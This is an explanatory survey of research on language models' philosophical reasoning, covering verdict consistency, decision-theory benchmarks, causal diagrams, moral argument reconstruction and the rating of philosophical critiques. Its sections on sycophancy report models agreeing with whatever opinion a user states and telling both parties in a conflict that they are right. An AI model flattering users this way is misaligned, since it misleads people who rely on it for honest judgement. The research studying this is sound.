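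Four reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude with extended thinking, still changed 19% of their verdicts when the instructions changed. Their written reasoning included more rechecking on the stories where their verdicts were least stable, presumably because those stories were harder.

Newer models did better on simple rewording. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same verdict on both wordings of a scenario in nine or ten of ten pairs, with or without reasoning. Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate for a model that was consistent on nine could well be about 75%. The study also varied the demographic details of the people in ten other scenarios. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5's verdict changed with these details in two scenarios and DeepSeek V3.1's in three. With reasoning,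 each model's verdict changed in only one.

Models are also inconsistent on questions with known answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that rewording changed whether a model's answer was correct on up to 23% of questions. The model often had the knowledge, since it answered at least one version correctly. *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions* (2026) compared unresolvable philosophical questions with checkable ones. Answers to the philosophical questions were only somewhat less stable than answers to the checkable ones. They were much more stable than what models said about their own experience after a prompt that directed their attention to themselves. So a lack of ground truth can't be the main cause of instability.

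### When the user has an opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the views its user expresses. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic built an early test for it, partly from PhilPapers Survey questions. Each prompt introduced an invented user, stated that user's opinion on a philosophical issue and asked for the model's view. Larger models were more likely to repeat the user's opinion.

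In *When Large Language Models contradict humans?*, Ranaldi and Pucci (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and two Mistral models on the same philosophical material, with 109 topics and nine invented identities. They added the question "Do you agree?" and swapped the yes and no options to see whether their order affected the answers. When one user affirmed a priori knowledge (knowledge that doesn't depend on experience) and another denied it, both GPT models and the largest Llama agreed with each of them. The Mistral models agreed with the user less often, but still did so on about 72% of the philosophical questions.

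If equal numbers of users take each side, a model with fixed opinions will agree with half of them. We would expect a 72% agreement rate from a model that follows the user on 44% of questions and keeps its own opinion on the rest, since 0.44 + 0.56 / 2 = 0.72. But a model that says yes to everything would score 100% on this test regardless of the user's opinion. Ranaldi and Pucci got similar results when they left out "Do you agree?", which makes it less likely that the models were just saying yes. The larger models were much less likely to accept a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, so they seem to have deferred to users mainly on matters of opinion.

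Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, used a design that separates siding with the user from a tendency to say yes. The user states a belief, such as that abortion is totally justified, then asks whether it is totally justified in half of the prompts and whether it is totally unjustified in the other half. In other prompts, the user holds the opposite belief. A model that always says yes, always says no or never changes its mind will side with the user half the time. Only a model influenced by the user's belief will do so more than 50% of the time.

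On this test, the six models sided with the user between 47% and 57% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were within two points of 50%, and only Qwen 2.5 and GPT-5 Nano were clearly above it. The only philosophical topic was whether Averroes, a twelfth-century philosopher from Córdoba, is the greatest philosopher in history. Adas and colleagues report a rate of 53% on this topic, but their p-value of 0.99 would fit only a rate below 50%, so one of the figures must be wrong. Ranking philosophers is also not a good test of philosophical reasoning.

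The models changed their answers much more when the user explicitly asked for reasons that supported or challenged the belief. The models gave the requested verdict 59% to 84% of the time, and 75% for Averroes. Adas and colleagues call this manipulation, though on a question of opinion it could also be ordinary cooperation, as when a teacher asks a student to argue one side. The same instruction also worked 75% of the time on whether a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, which is more worrying. Some models mentioned that they don't on a curved surface, which is correct, but most people asking the question mean a flat triangle.

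Stating an opinion can also push models away from it. In one of the Reddit posts, a man had questioned his girlfriend's request for tea because caffeine makes her very anxious. Three of Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's four models found no one at fault. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three of the four blamed him. Across all the posts, such self-defence slightly increased the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator. Remarks that other people had criticised the narrator had a larger effect, of 4.3 percentage points.

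A one-sentence opinion may be too weak a test, because real users usually tell a whole story from their own side. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite a study in which Cheng and colleagues gave models opposing accounts of the same conflicts. The models supported both sides in nearly half of the cases.

### A model trained on its own judgements

If inconsistency is a fault, developers might try to train it away. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes an attempt to improve a small model's moral judgement by rewarding it for good arguments. The model was a version of Gemma 4 with about four billion effective parameters.

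The training questions came from four classic works of literature, including *Les Misérables*. A larger model extracted dilemmas in which a character has two duties, and a logic program confirmed that the character could fulfil either but not both. This left 156 dilemmas. The researchers combined each of them with five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, to make 780 prompts. Training on each prompt worked as follows:

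1. The model wrote eight answers, each arguing from the assigned theory.
2. The same model then judged the answers in a round-robin tournament, in which every answer met every other. This made 28 pairs, and it judged each pair in both orders. If it preferred a different answer when the order changed, the match counted as a tie.
3. From the results, the researchers estimated a strength s for each answer, assuming that answer i beats answer j with probability exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + ν exp(sⱼ)). The constant ν is greater than 1 to leave room for ties. If ν were 1.5, two equally strong answers would each win 40% of the time and tie 20% of the time.
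4. They subtracted a penalty for being longer than the other answers, and compared each score with the average of the other seven. Training made the answers with above-average scores more likely.

No one told the model which duty should win, and no person graded its arguments. Its preferences mostly matched people's ratings on an existing set of arguments when the difference in quality was large. So it had some ability to recognise a good argument, at least by ordinary readers' standards.

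After training, the model was more decisive. The researchers tested it on hard moral choices from another dataset, presenting each pair of options in both orders. Changing the order reversed its choice in 14.3% of cases before training and 6.6% afterwards. On 1,391 everyday requests for advice, the share of vague or indirect replies fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. Its training answers also contained more words such as "must" and "should", and fewer such as "because" and "though".

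But the trained model also accepted the user's description of a situation more often. If someone asks how to make their sister apologise, for instance, a good adviser might ask whether the sister has anything to apologise for. When the trained model scored the replies itself, the rate of accepting the user's framing rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. When a larger model scored the same replies, the rise was 4.3 points. Training made almost no difference to sycophancy, which De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues measured by presenting a conflict from each person's side. The model told both people that they were in the right in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% after. Its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell slightly, from 56.5% to 53.4%.

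De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will base them on the premises that are easiest to find, which are those in the user's message. A comparison gives some support for this. When they showed the model four example answers in the prompt instead of training it, it reversed only 2.1% of its choices but accepted the user's framing 29% of the time. Its sycophancy fell to 26.8%, though, so accepting someone's premises and taking their side are different faults.

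The changes in framing and accuracy are small, and the researchers trained only one size of model. They repeated the experiment with two variations, one of which used dilemmas that didn't come from literature. Both times, the model's answers became more consistent when the options swapped places, but the model didn't become less sycophantic. Still, the results show that one kind of consistency can improve without the judgements themselves improving.

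### Professional philosophers change their answers too

It would be unfair to expect perfect consistency from a model if philosophers don't achieve it. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Some were trolley cases, which involved either pulling a switch or pushing a man. The order shouldn't matter if people judge each case only by what happens in it.

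The order mattered about as much for the philosophers as for the other two groups. It even affected how many philosophers later endorsed related general principles, such as the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm as a means differently from harm as a side effect. The philosophers seem to have fitted their principles to the verdicts they had just given.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second study, published in 2015, also tested framing. In one question, participants chose between public health programmes, with the same outcomes described either as lives saved or as deaths. Philosophers were again no less affected than other academics. Asking them to pause and consider other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effect, and neither did expertise on the issues in question.

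These results don't show whether philosophers are more consistent than models. Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave different people the scenarios in different orders and compared the groups, while the model experiments usually compare one model's answers across wordings. If approval of pulling the switch is 20 percentage points lower in one group, at least 20% of people would presumably have answered differently in the other order, but the figure could be much higher because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Philosophers also saw the scenarios one after another and could remember their earlier answers, whereas researchers normally give a model each wording in a fresh conversation. A fair comparison would require giving the same philosophers several wordings of a question, far enough apart for them to forget their earlier answers.

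### Does inconsistency show that a model has no view?

Moore and colleagues assume that holding a value requires being consistent about it. This is plausible, since if a model calls euthanasia acceptable in one wording and wrong in another, there seems to be no fact about which it thinks. But that inconsistency is evidence only about the model's views on euthanasia. Röttger and colleagues found that their models gave the same answer on some propositions however they were asked, while on others the answer varied with the prompt, more like a draw from a range of opinions. The models may have had something like a view on the first kind of proposition but not on the second.

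Rewording a question can slightly change its meaning. Moore and colleagues removed three of their 657 rewordings on controversial topics for this reason. One changed the question from whether the government should provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants to whether doing so was its responsibility. Someone could think it would be good to do this without thinking it a duty. Likewise, someone who denies that the repairman should not rob the store may think only that he is allowed to, not that he should. Philosophers often make progress by noticing such differences, so a model that ignored them would be a worse philosopher. But replacing "Case 1" with "(A)", or "thoughts" with "view", gives a model no reason to change its moral judgement.

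Models may also change their answers because they are uncertain. If a model gives a 52% probability to one answer and has to choose, a trivial change may be enough to change its answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts changed most on the stories where a model already varied from one run to the next. It is reasonable to be undecided about a hard case, and the inconsistency might disappear if the model could say so. But we would expect an undecided model to sound tentative, and when stories were put in the third person, which changed about a quarter of the verdicts, the models' explanations sounded more confident.

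It can also be reasonable to move towards the questioner's view. If a philosophy professor tells you that you are wrong about a priori knowledge, that is some evidence that you are, and you might become less sure. But it doesn't justify agreeing completely with the professor and then with the next person, who believes the opposite. In a sycophancy test that allows only yes or no, a small, reasonable change in confidence can look the same as complete agreement with the questioner.

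High consistency is weak evidence of competence. A program that stored one answer to each question in the PhilPapers Survey, and could recognise the question in any wording, would be perfectly consistent under rewording or pressure, but it would also never respond to a good objection. To tell such a program from a competent reasoner, researchers would have to include changes that ought to alter the answer. For example, they could make the predictor in Newcomb's problem no more accurate than a coin toss. This removes the usual case for taking one box, so a model that still recommends taking one box is only repeating a memorised answer.

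## How do models do on philosophical problems that have checkable answers?

Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem, but people on either side can work out what a particular theory recommends. Questions about what a theory recommends have answers that follow from stated assumptions, so researchers use them to score a model's skill separately from its opinions. In decision theory, the best models now answer nearly all of these questions correctly. Results on causation, moral argument and law are harder to interpret, because the answer keys depend partly on someone's judgement.

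### What two decision theories recommend

Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the best expected outcome, given that you perform it. Causal decision theory counts only what your act would bring about. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time, the evidential theory compares

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000

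and recommends one box. The causal theory recommends both, because your choice can't change what is already in the opaque box. Robert Nozick, who first published the problem in 1969, argued that both ways of reasoning seem valid, as *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts.

Now suppose the opaque box can hold at most $1,001. The evidential values become $990.99 for one box and $1,010.01 for both, so the evidential theory also recommends taking both. It would recommend one box only if the predictor were right more than about 99.95% of the time. Supporters of either theory would accept this answer. A model that had only memorised that evidential decision theorists take one box would get it wrong.

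### A test of decision theory

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of multiple-choice questions about "Newcomb-like" problems, in which your decision is evidence about the behaviour of similar agents or of someone predicting you. The dataset includes capability questions, which have a correct answer, and attitude questions, which ask for a verdict where decision theorists disagree.

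*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes both capability and attitude questions. One capability question is whether Alice should wear a sleep mask when she faces a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Someone who would take both boxes on seeing a million dollars may do better not to look. In one attitude question, two exact copies of an agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The causal theory recommends defecting, while the evidential theory recommends cooperating because the other copy will almost certainly make the same choice.

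*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor called DTBench, which has 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and Emery Cooper independently checked them all. Guessing would score 40% on the capability questions, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 98%. Corrected for guessing as in the Dennett experiment, that corresponds to knowing about 97% of the answers. Most of the questions are original, so recalling published puzzles can't explain much of this score unless the questions themselves have leaked into the training data.

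### Why do stronger models prefer one box?

The 2024 study also found that models with higher capability scores were more likely to take one box. According to the LessWrong post *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, one-boxing also correlated with higher scores on general tests of ability. Later models have mostly taken one box too. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported that result from an informal check in 2025, and the LessWrong post found the same in early 2026 for seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2. Oesterheld's team has found that the link with capability persists in newer models, though it is much stronger among Anthropic's models than OpenAI's.

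One-boxing may be correct, and more capable models may be better at working out why. There are also other explanations besides copying from LessWrong. People who rate models' answers may like one-boxing because it sounds cooperative. Companies also copy each other's methods, so a slight bias in one company's models could spread to the rest. These influences could lead models in general to choose one box, but they would explain the link with ability only if they affected stronger models more.

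The link could arise even if ability had no effect on opinion. Suppose every model chooses one box 80% of the time when it understands the question and picks at random between the two options when it doesn't. A model that understands 20% of the questions would take one box 56% of the time, and a model that understands 95% would do so about 79% of the time. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this explanation using groups of capability and attitude questions about the same scenario. General ability still predicted a model's attitude after they controlled for how well it understood the scenario, so confusion among the weaker models is probably not the whole explanation.

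A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested a reason specific to language models: they may know that their output is predictable, which would make the predictor more believable. The post's author replied that most models run at a temperature above 0. This objection is weak because Newcomb's problem doesn't require a perfect predictor.

The post also replaced the million dollars with $1,001. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes, and DeepSeek justified this with the calculation above. Grok did the same calculation, which favored two boxes, but still took one. The post calls Grok's choice more principled, but neither theory recommends it when the predictor is right 99% of the time. Claude also took one box, reasoning that with a reliable predictor it would get $1,001 instead of $1,000. This is correct if the predictor is never wrong.

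A model that takes one box in Newcomb's problem may not follow evidential decision theory in other cases. In the smoking lesion problem, a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Causal decision theory recommends smoking if you enjoy it. A simple version of evidential decision theory recommends against it, because smoking is evidence that you have the gene. Six of the seven models chose to smoke, and Qwen declined to give a personal answer. The six models' answers fit functional decision theory, which recommends the output of your decision procedure that would have the best results. They also fit a more sophisticated evidential theory, on which your desire to smoke is already evidence about the gene and acting on it provides no further evidence.

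Some attitude questions also measure other things. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* quotes one that asks whether an assistant must warn Alice after noticing that her program will train an AI agent to behave more as causal decision theory recommends. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as the causal answer, but it may only have thought that the matter didn't require a warning. Cooper attributes 16 of this model's departures from the evidential answers to "confounded" questions. Some of these ask whether the model agrees with a particular argument, and someone can accept a theory but still think an argument for it is bad.

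### Finding the cause in a neuron diagram

Philosophers of causation often test their theories on neuron diagrams, which David Lewis popularised. Each circle represents a neuron that fires or doesn't, and the lines show which neurons stimulate or block others. In *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025) described 25 of these diagrams in words and asked chatbots whether the last neuron fires and what causes it to fire or not.

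In the best-known diagram, neurons A and C both fire. C makes D fire, and D makes E fire. A would have made E fire through B, but C blocks B. Most people judge that C caused E to fire and that A did not. Yet E would have fired even without C, because A would then have made B fire. This is a problem for the simple view that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened.

GPT-4 answered this one correctly. It identified the causes correctly in 13 of the 25 diagrams and partly in two more, while GPT-3.5 did so in only one. GPT-4 did better on whether the last neuron fires, getting all but two right. Vervoort and Nikolaev ran these tests in 2023 and early 2024, so the scores are out of date. In February 2025 they also tried DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini. They conclude that chatbots can already identify causes correctly in some cases that philosophers hotly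 debate.

The rules of the diagram settle whether the last neuron fires, but they may not settle what caused it to fire. In another diagram, A sets off a chain that makes E fire unless F fires. C sets off B, which would make F fire, but C also sets off D, which stops F. So F doesn't fire, and E does. GPT-4 answered that E doesn't fire, and gave as its reason that F didn't. This gets the rule backwards and is a mistake on any theory of causation.

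The answer key for the causes of E is more disputable. It lists A and D but not C, because C only removed a threat that it had created. But C caused D to fire, and some philosophers think a cause of a cause is always a cause of the final effect. A model that agreed with them would be marked wrong.

Vervoort and Nikolaev took the intuitive verdicts in a 2013 textbook by L. A. Paul and Ned Hall as correct for the diagrams that appear there, and used their own verdicts for the rest. They also wrote a new definition of "cause" that yields all of these verdicts. Some of the diagrams were variations that had helped them develop the definition, so its success on the 25 diagrams is not independent evidence that the answer key is right. They defend the key by arguing that people's intuitions mostly converge after a little training, and that the test needs only a reasonable standard. This seems fair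 for the backup assassin. But a model could also match familiar intuitions because they appear in its training data, and agreement with the key can't rule this out.

### Noticing what matters in a moral case

Ethics has no accepted key for what to do in a hard case, but researchers can test some of the steps that lead to a verdict. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, divided moral competence into five tasks:

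1. Identify the morally relevant features of a case.
2. Decide how important each one is.
3. Explain why each one matters.
4. Combine these reasons into an overall judgement.
5. Say what further information would help.

The researchers gave these tasks to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and to members of the public. The first experiment used 12 short stories from earlier research. They chose the best human answer to each story, and 590 people compared answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any task, and four did better at identifying relevant features. By the study's estimates, people would prefer GPT-4o's answer to the human one on this task about 58% of the time.

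Kilov and colleagues suspected that the stories made the task too easy. Published moral dilemmas usually leave out irrelevant details and use words such as "steal" or "lie", from which the reader can tell what is at stake. In a second experiment, they took 12 cases from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded language and mixed the relevant features with irrelevant ones. This time no model was significantly better than the public at identifying the relevant features, and three were worse. Claude's score fell from about 53% to 41%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash scored about 45% and DeepSeek V3 about 47%. The models did about as well as the public at giving reasons and reaching conclusions.

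Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard tests overestimate models' moral reasoning. However, the second set of cases was new as well as less clearly labelled, so the models may have done worse because they could no longer rely on stories from their training data. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could write new cases in two versions, one that points out the relevant features and one that hides them. Most of the judges in the first experiment lived in North America and most in the second lived in Britain, which may also have made some difference.

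The second experiment included answers from professional philosophers, and the judges rated them no higher than the public's. Expertise may not help with everyday cases, or the judges may have been unable to recognise expert reasoning. If they were unable to, their preferences are also a poor measure of the models' reasoning.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026), co-written by a member of the same team, defends newer models against a different pessimistic result. It reexamines MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers listed the points a good analysis should cover. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 covered 68% to 72% of the points when they wrote ordinary analyses, and 84% to 89% when they had to write a list of criteria, as the philosophers had. An essay that omits a point is therefore weak evidence that the model couldn't have thought of it.

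But listing points seems too easy to distinguish good reasoners from poor ones. Mistral 7B, a small and old model, covered 86% of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The measure also doesn't penalise irrelevant points, so a long, general list can score well. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that organising considerations into a sound answer is a separate ability. Their dilemmas were carefully prepared, so the results don't show whether newer models notice what matters among irrelevant details.

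### Reconstructing a moral argument

*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, July 2026) uses arguments from three encyclopedia articles on ethical theories. A model was given the premises and had to find the conclusion, or was given the conclusion and had to find the premises. This tests whether the model can follow an argument, not whether it agrees with it.

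One argument concerns an experience machine that guarantees maximum pleasure but cuts its user off from reality. If pleasure and pain were all that mattered, refusing the machine would be irrational. But refusing isn't irrational, because things such as real friendship and knowledge are valuable in themselves. The model has to conclude that pleasure is not the only thing with intrinsic value.

Another AI model compared each answer with the key. The score depends on precision P, the share of the model's claims that match the key, and recall R, the share of the key's claims that the model found:

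F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on average, where a perfect answer scores 1. A model can score this low even when it finds the right conclusion. If the answer key has one conclusion and a model lists four, including the right one, its precision is 0.25 and its recall is 1, which gives a score of 0.4. Kierans and colleagues read the reasoning of one model, Claude Opus 4.5, and found that it often lost points by listing extra conclusions. It also lost points when it split one claim into two, because the grader often matched neither half.

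They therefore ran follow-up experiments on five models. The biggest improvement came from telling a model how many premises to find.

| Model | F1 when asked for all premises | F1 when told the number |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.49 | 0.67 |

Explaining what counts as an argument also helped most models. Asking for exactly one conclusion raised GPT-5.1's score to 0.67 but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 0.20. Much of the apparent weakness was thus a mismatch between the models' answers and the expected ones.

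In another follow-up, Kierans and colleagues gave the models the premises without the encyclopedia passage. The models' scores for finding the conclusion barely fell, and often rose. The researchers infer that the models already knew these famous arguments. But a good reasoner could also work out the conclusion from the premises alone. A test with newly invented arguments could separate recall from inference.

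Even the improved scores are hard to interpret, because no one has given the test to human experts. A single AI model drafted the answer key, one person reviewed it, and the automatic grader's scores agreed only moderately with a human grader's. The benchmark does show that models can recover much of the structure of well-known moral arguments, but Kierans and colleagues caution that it doesn't show whether models can apply a theory to a new case.

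### Predicting a judge's ruling

Legal philosophy allows another kind of check, because models' predictions can be compared with how judges who hold different views of the law ruled on real cases. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, tested ten models on 110 US Supreme Court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. A model first read a judge's earlier opinions and built a profile by scoring them on 14 questions, such as whether a judge should follow a law's text or its purpose. It then received the facts of a new case and the profile, without the judge's name, and predicted the judge's answer to the main legal question.

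Without a profile, the models would be right exactly half the time, because they had the same information about both judges and the judges disagreed. With a profile, they were right 62% of the time on average. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 71%, while GPT-5.6 Luna was barely above chance, at 52%.

The models also seem to have remembered many of the cases. Without a profile, their answers matched the court's actual decision 91% of the time. Remembering the outcomes probably made dissents harder to predict. With the profile, the models predicted dissenting judges' answers correctly only 41% of the time, compared with 83% for judges in the majority.

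The improvement over 50% suggests that models can apply a legal outlook they are given, which is a separate skill from having the right outlook. But they might instead have used the profile to guess the judge's politics. Removing the question about conservatism and liberalism left most of the gain, but answers to other questions, such as those on equality and government power, also indicate a judge's politics. Judges also may not rule according to their philosophy, so a wrong prediction isn't always a mistake in reasoning.

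### Does the skill carry over to open questions?

These tests mostly supply the assumptions that philosophers argue about. A model could work out what both decision theories recommend in every DTBench question and still have no good reason to prefer either theory. But open questions also require working out what a theory implies, because someone who gets the implications wrong can't properly judge an objection based on them. Failure on a clear, checkable question is therefore stronger evidence about a model's philosophical ability than success, unless the format caused the failure.

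Checkable questions are also where we would expect models to do best in philosophy, because developers can reward correct answers during training. Cooper and colleagues point out that models are typically worse at tasks that no one can verify by experiment or mathematics. Models may therefore do worse in the rest of philosophy than their high scores on DTBench suggest.

Cooper and colleagues combine DTBench with two other tests. One compares models' ratings of objections to philosophical positions with experts' ratings. The other looks for contradictions in models' beliefs about conceptual questions. For example, a model might estimate the probability that claim A is true, while a separate copy estimates the probability that A and another claim, B, are both true. The second estimate should never be higher than the first, and researchers can check this without knowing whether either claim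 is true.

In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 was close to a perfect score on DTBench, but the best models were still well below the estimated ceilings on the other two tests. So a model can apply decision theories almost flawlessly and still hold inconsistent beliefs about open questions.

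## Can models tell a good philosophical objection from a bad one?

The Conceptual Reasoning Index gives the most weight to a test that compares models' ratings of objections with experts' ratings. The test grew out of *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, which Cooper and colleagues dated September 2025 and posted in July 2026. The best models of 2025 could usually pick the better of two objections, but their ratings differed from an expert's more than other experts' ratings did. Newer models have narrowed the gap. However, most of the expert ratings come from one person, and a model might sometimes recognise a weak objection by its style.

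### Grading arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues start from two theses. The first is that people can evaluate arguments about questions with no answer key, and with less controversy than they evaluate the conclusions. The second is that evaluating arguments helps people make progress on the conclusions.

One objection to utilitarianism is that it conflicts with our intuitions about trolley cases, where it seems to matter how a death comes about as well as how many people die. Another is that it has trouble with infinite amounts of well-being, since adding one more happy life to an infinite total doesn't make the total any larger. Even if we don't know whether utilitarianism is true, we can see that the first objection is more central to it and that the second is harder to dispute because it relies less on intuition.

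Cooper and colleagues have people rate each objection against a particular text, because Bob's objections are easier to compare when we know what Alice has already said. If she was discussing only finite cases, his second objection is nearly irrelevant. If she has already explained why she distrusts intuitions about trolleys, he needs to do more than mention them.

They support the second thesis by pointing out that people typically construct and consider arguments to reach conclusions in philosophy. This shows that people rely on arguments, but not that arguments lead them to the truth. The dataset can test only the first thesis.

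### Positions, critiques and ratings

The dataset contains 442 positions (texts that state or defend a view) and 951 critiques, each objecting to one position. The topics include ethics, the mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety. The researchers adapted 168 positions from books and took 108 from magazines, blogs and forums. Another 41 came from volunteers' philosophy coursework.

Models wrote 478 of the critiques. To find ones that were difficult to judge, the researchers generated many, had their best model judges rate them all, and picked those on which the judges disagreed. They added some that the judges had rated highly, rightly or wrongly, and made the final selection by hand. The dataset may therefore be especially hard for the models that served as judges, because it includes some critiques they misjudged.

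Six people produced 1,458 ratings, of which Emery Cooper gave 946 and Caspar Oesterheld 211. A short position and critique took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate. Except in some early ratings, the raters couldn't see where a critique came from, though they could often guess when a model had written it. They used seven scales, each from 0 to 1.

| Scale | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
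| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can work out what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Multiplying strength by centrality gives the extent to which a critique refutes the whole position. Raters often agreed on this product while scoring strength and centrality differently. One position is that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is good because it lets them be honest without thinking strategically. The critique describes a voter who likes two candidates almost equally but has a strategic reason to vote for only one. Cooper gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while Lukas Finnveden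 gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave it 0.35 overall.

The instructions to raters also reflect some views about what makes a good objection. Objecting to dualism only on the grounds that most philosophers reject it gets zero for strength, although survey comparisons rely on that kind of expert opinion. A complaint that would fit any text, such as that the position doesn't justify its claims, generally gets zero too, as does a point that anyone holding the position would already have taken into account. If a position is ambiguous, raters give the most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. Raters therefore have to think about how a sensible defender would reply.

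### Aunt Dahlia and the is-ought gap

Many philosophers think that we can't derive a conclusion about what someone ought to do from premises that only describe what is the case. One position in the dataset claims to bridge this "is-ought gap" as follows:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

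The argument is valid, so its conclusion must be true if its premises are. According to the position, both premises are descriptive, because the first is about what someone believes and the second about whether her beliefs are true.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection fails because the word appears only as part of what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thinks that nobody ever ought to do anything could accept the premise and add that she is mistaken. The critique's three raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05.

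Another critique is that the argument works only if its second premise implies that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do. Anyone who accepts that has already accepted a claim about what people ought to do, so the argument doesn't derive an "ought" from an "is". The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 overall, one of its largest mistakes on the dataset. It acknowledged that the first premise is grammatically descriptive, which should have led it to the right answer. But it then argued that the premise "smuggles in normative content" through the belief, and called this a well-known fallacy. Objecting that a premise contains a hidden "ought" is a standard reply to attempts to bridge the is-ought gap, and the model may have recognised the reply without checking whether it applied to this premise. Cooper and colleagues consider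 this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. Including examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

A defender of the argument could answer the successful critique. If Aunt Dahlia had no moral beliefs, the second premise would imply nothing about what anyone ought to do. So perhaps neither premise is a moral claim by itself, and we get an "ought" only by combining them. A rater who took this reply seriously might give the critique less than 1, but would still rate it well above the first critique.

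### The weighted pairwise ranking error

Cooper and colleagues' main measure compares the order in which a model and an expert rank critiques of the same position. For each pair, the model gets no penalty if its overall scores put the critiques in the expert's order. If it reverses them, the penalty is the difference between the expert's two scores, and if it gives them equal scores, the penalty is half that difference. For a position with N pairs, the error is

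E = (1 / N) Σ wᵢⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ|,

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the expert's scores for a pair of critiques, and w is 1 for a reversal, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. The researchers then average the errors over all positions.

Suppose an expert scores critiques A, B and C at 0, 0.3 and 1.0, while a model scores them at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8.

| Pair | Expert's scores | Model's scores | Same order? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
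| A and B | 0 and 0.3 | 0.9 and 0.2 | No | 0.3 |
| A and C | 0 and 1.0 | 0.9 and 0.8 | No | 1.0 |
| B and C | 0.3 and 1.0 | 0.2 and 0.8 | Yes | 0 |

The error is 1.3 / 3, or about 0.43. Random guessing would reverse each pair half the time, for an average error of (0.3 + 1.0 + 0.7) / 6, or about 0.33. This model did worse than guessing because it gave its highest score to the worst critique. Reversing two critiques that the expert had scored 0.45 and 0.43 would have added a penalty of only 0.02, which is sensible because such a small difference may be noise.

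The measure doesn't depend on whether a model is generous or strict overall. Many models are poor at giving absolute scores. The experts' average overall rating was a little over 0.3. When Cooper and colleagues measured the squared distance between the models' ratings and the experts', only a few frontier models did better than a program that gives every critique the average rating.

### How the models did

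The ranking covers 856 pairs of critiques on 255 positions and uses Cooper's ratings as the standard. Guessing produced an error of 0.173. Since guessing incurs half of the possible penalties, a model that reversed every pair would have an error of about 0.346. Dividing a model's error by 0.346 gives the approximate share of comparisons it got wrong, with clearer cases counting for more.

| Model | Error | Share wrong (weighted) |
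|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 23% |
| o3-pro | 0.083 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 42% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.148 | 43% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 | 46% |
| Random guessing | 0.173 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.174 | 50% |

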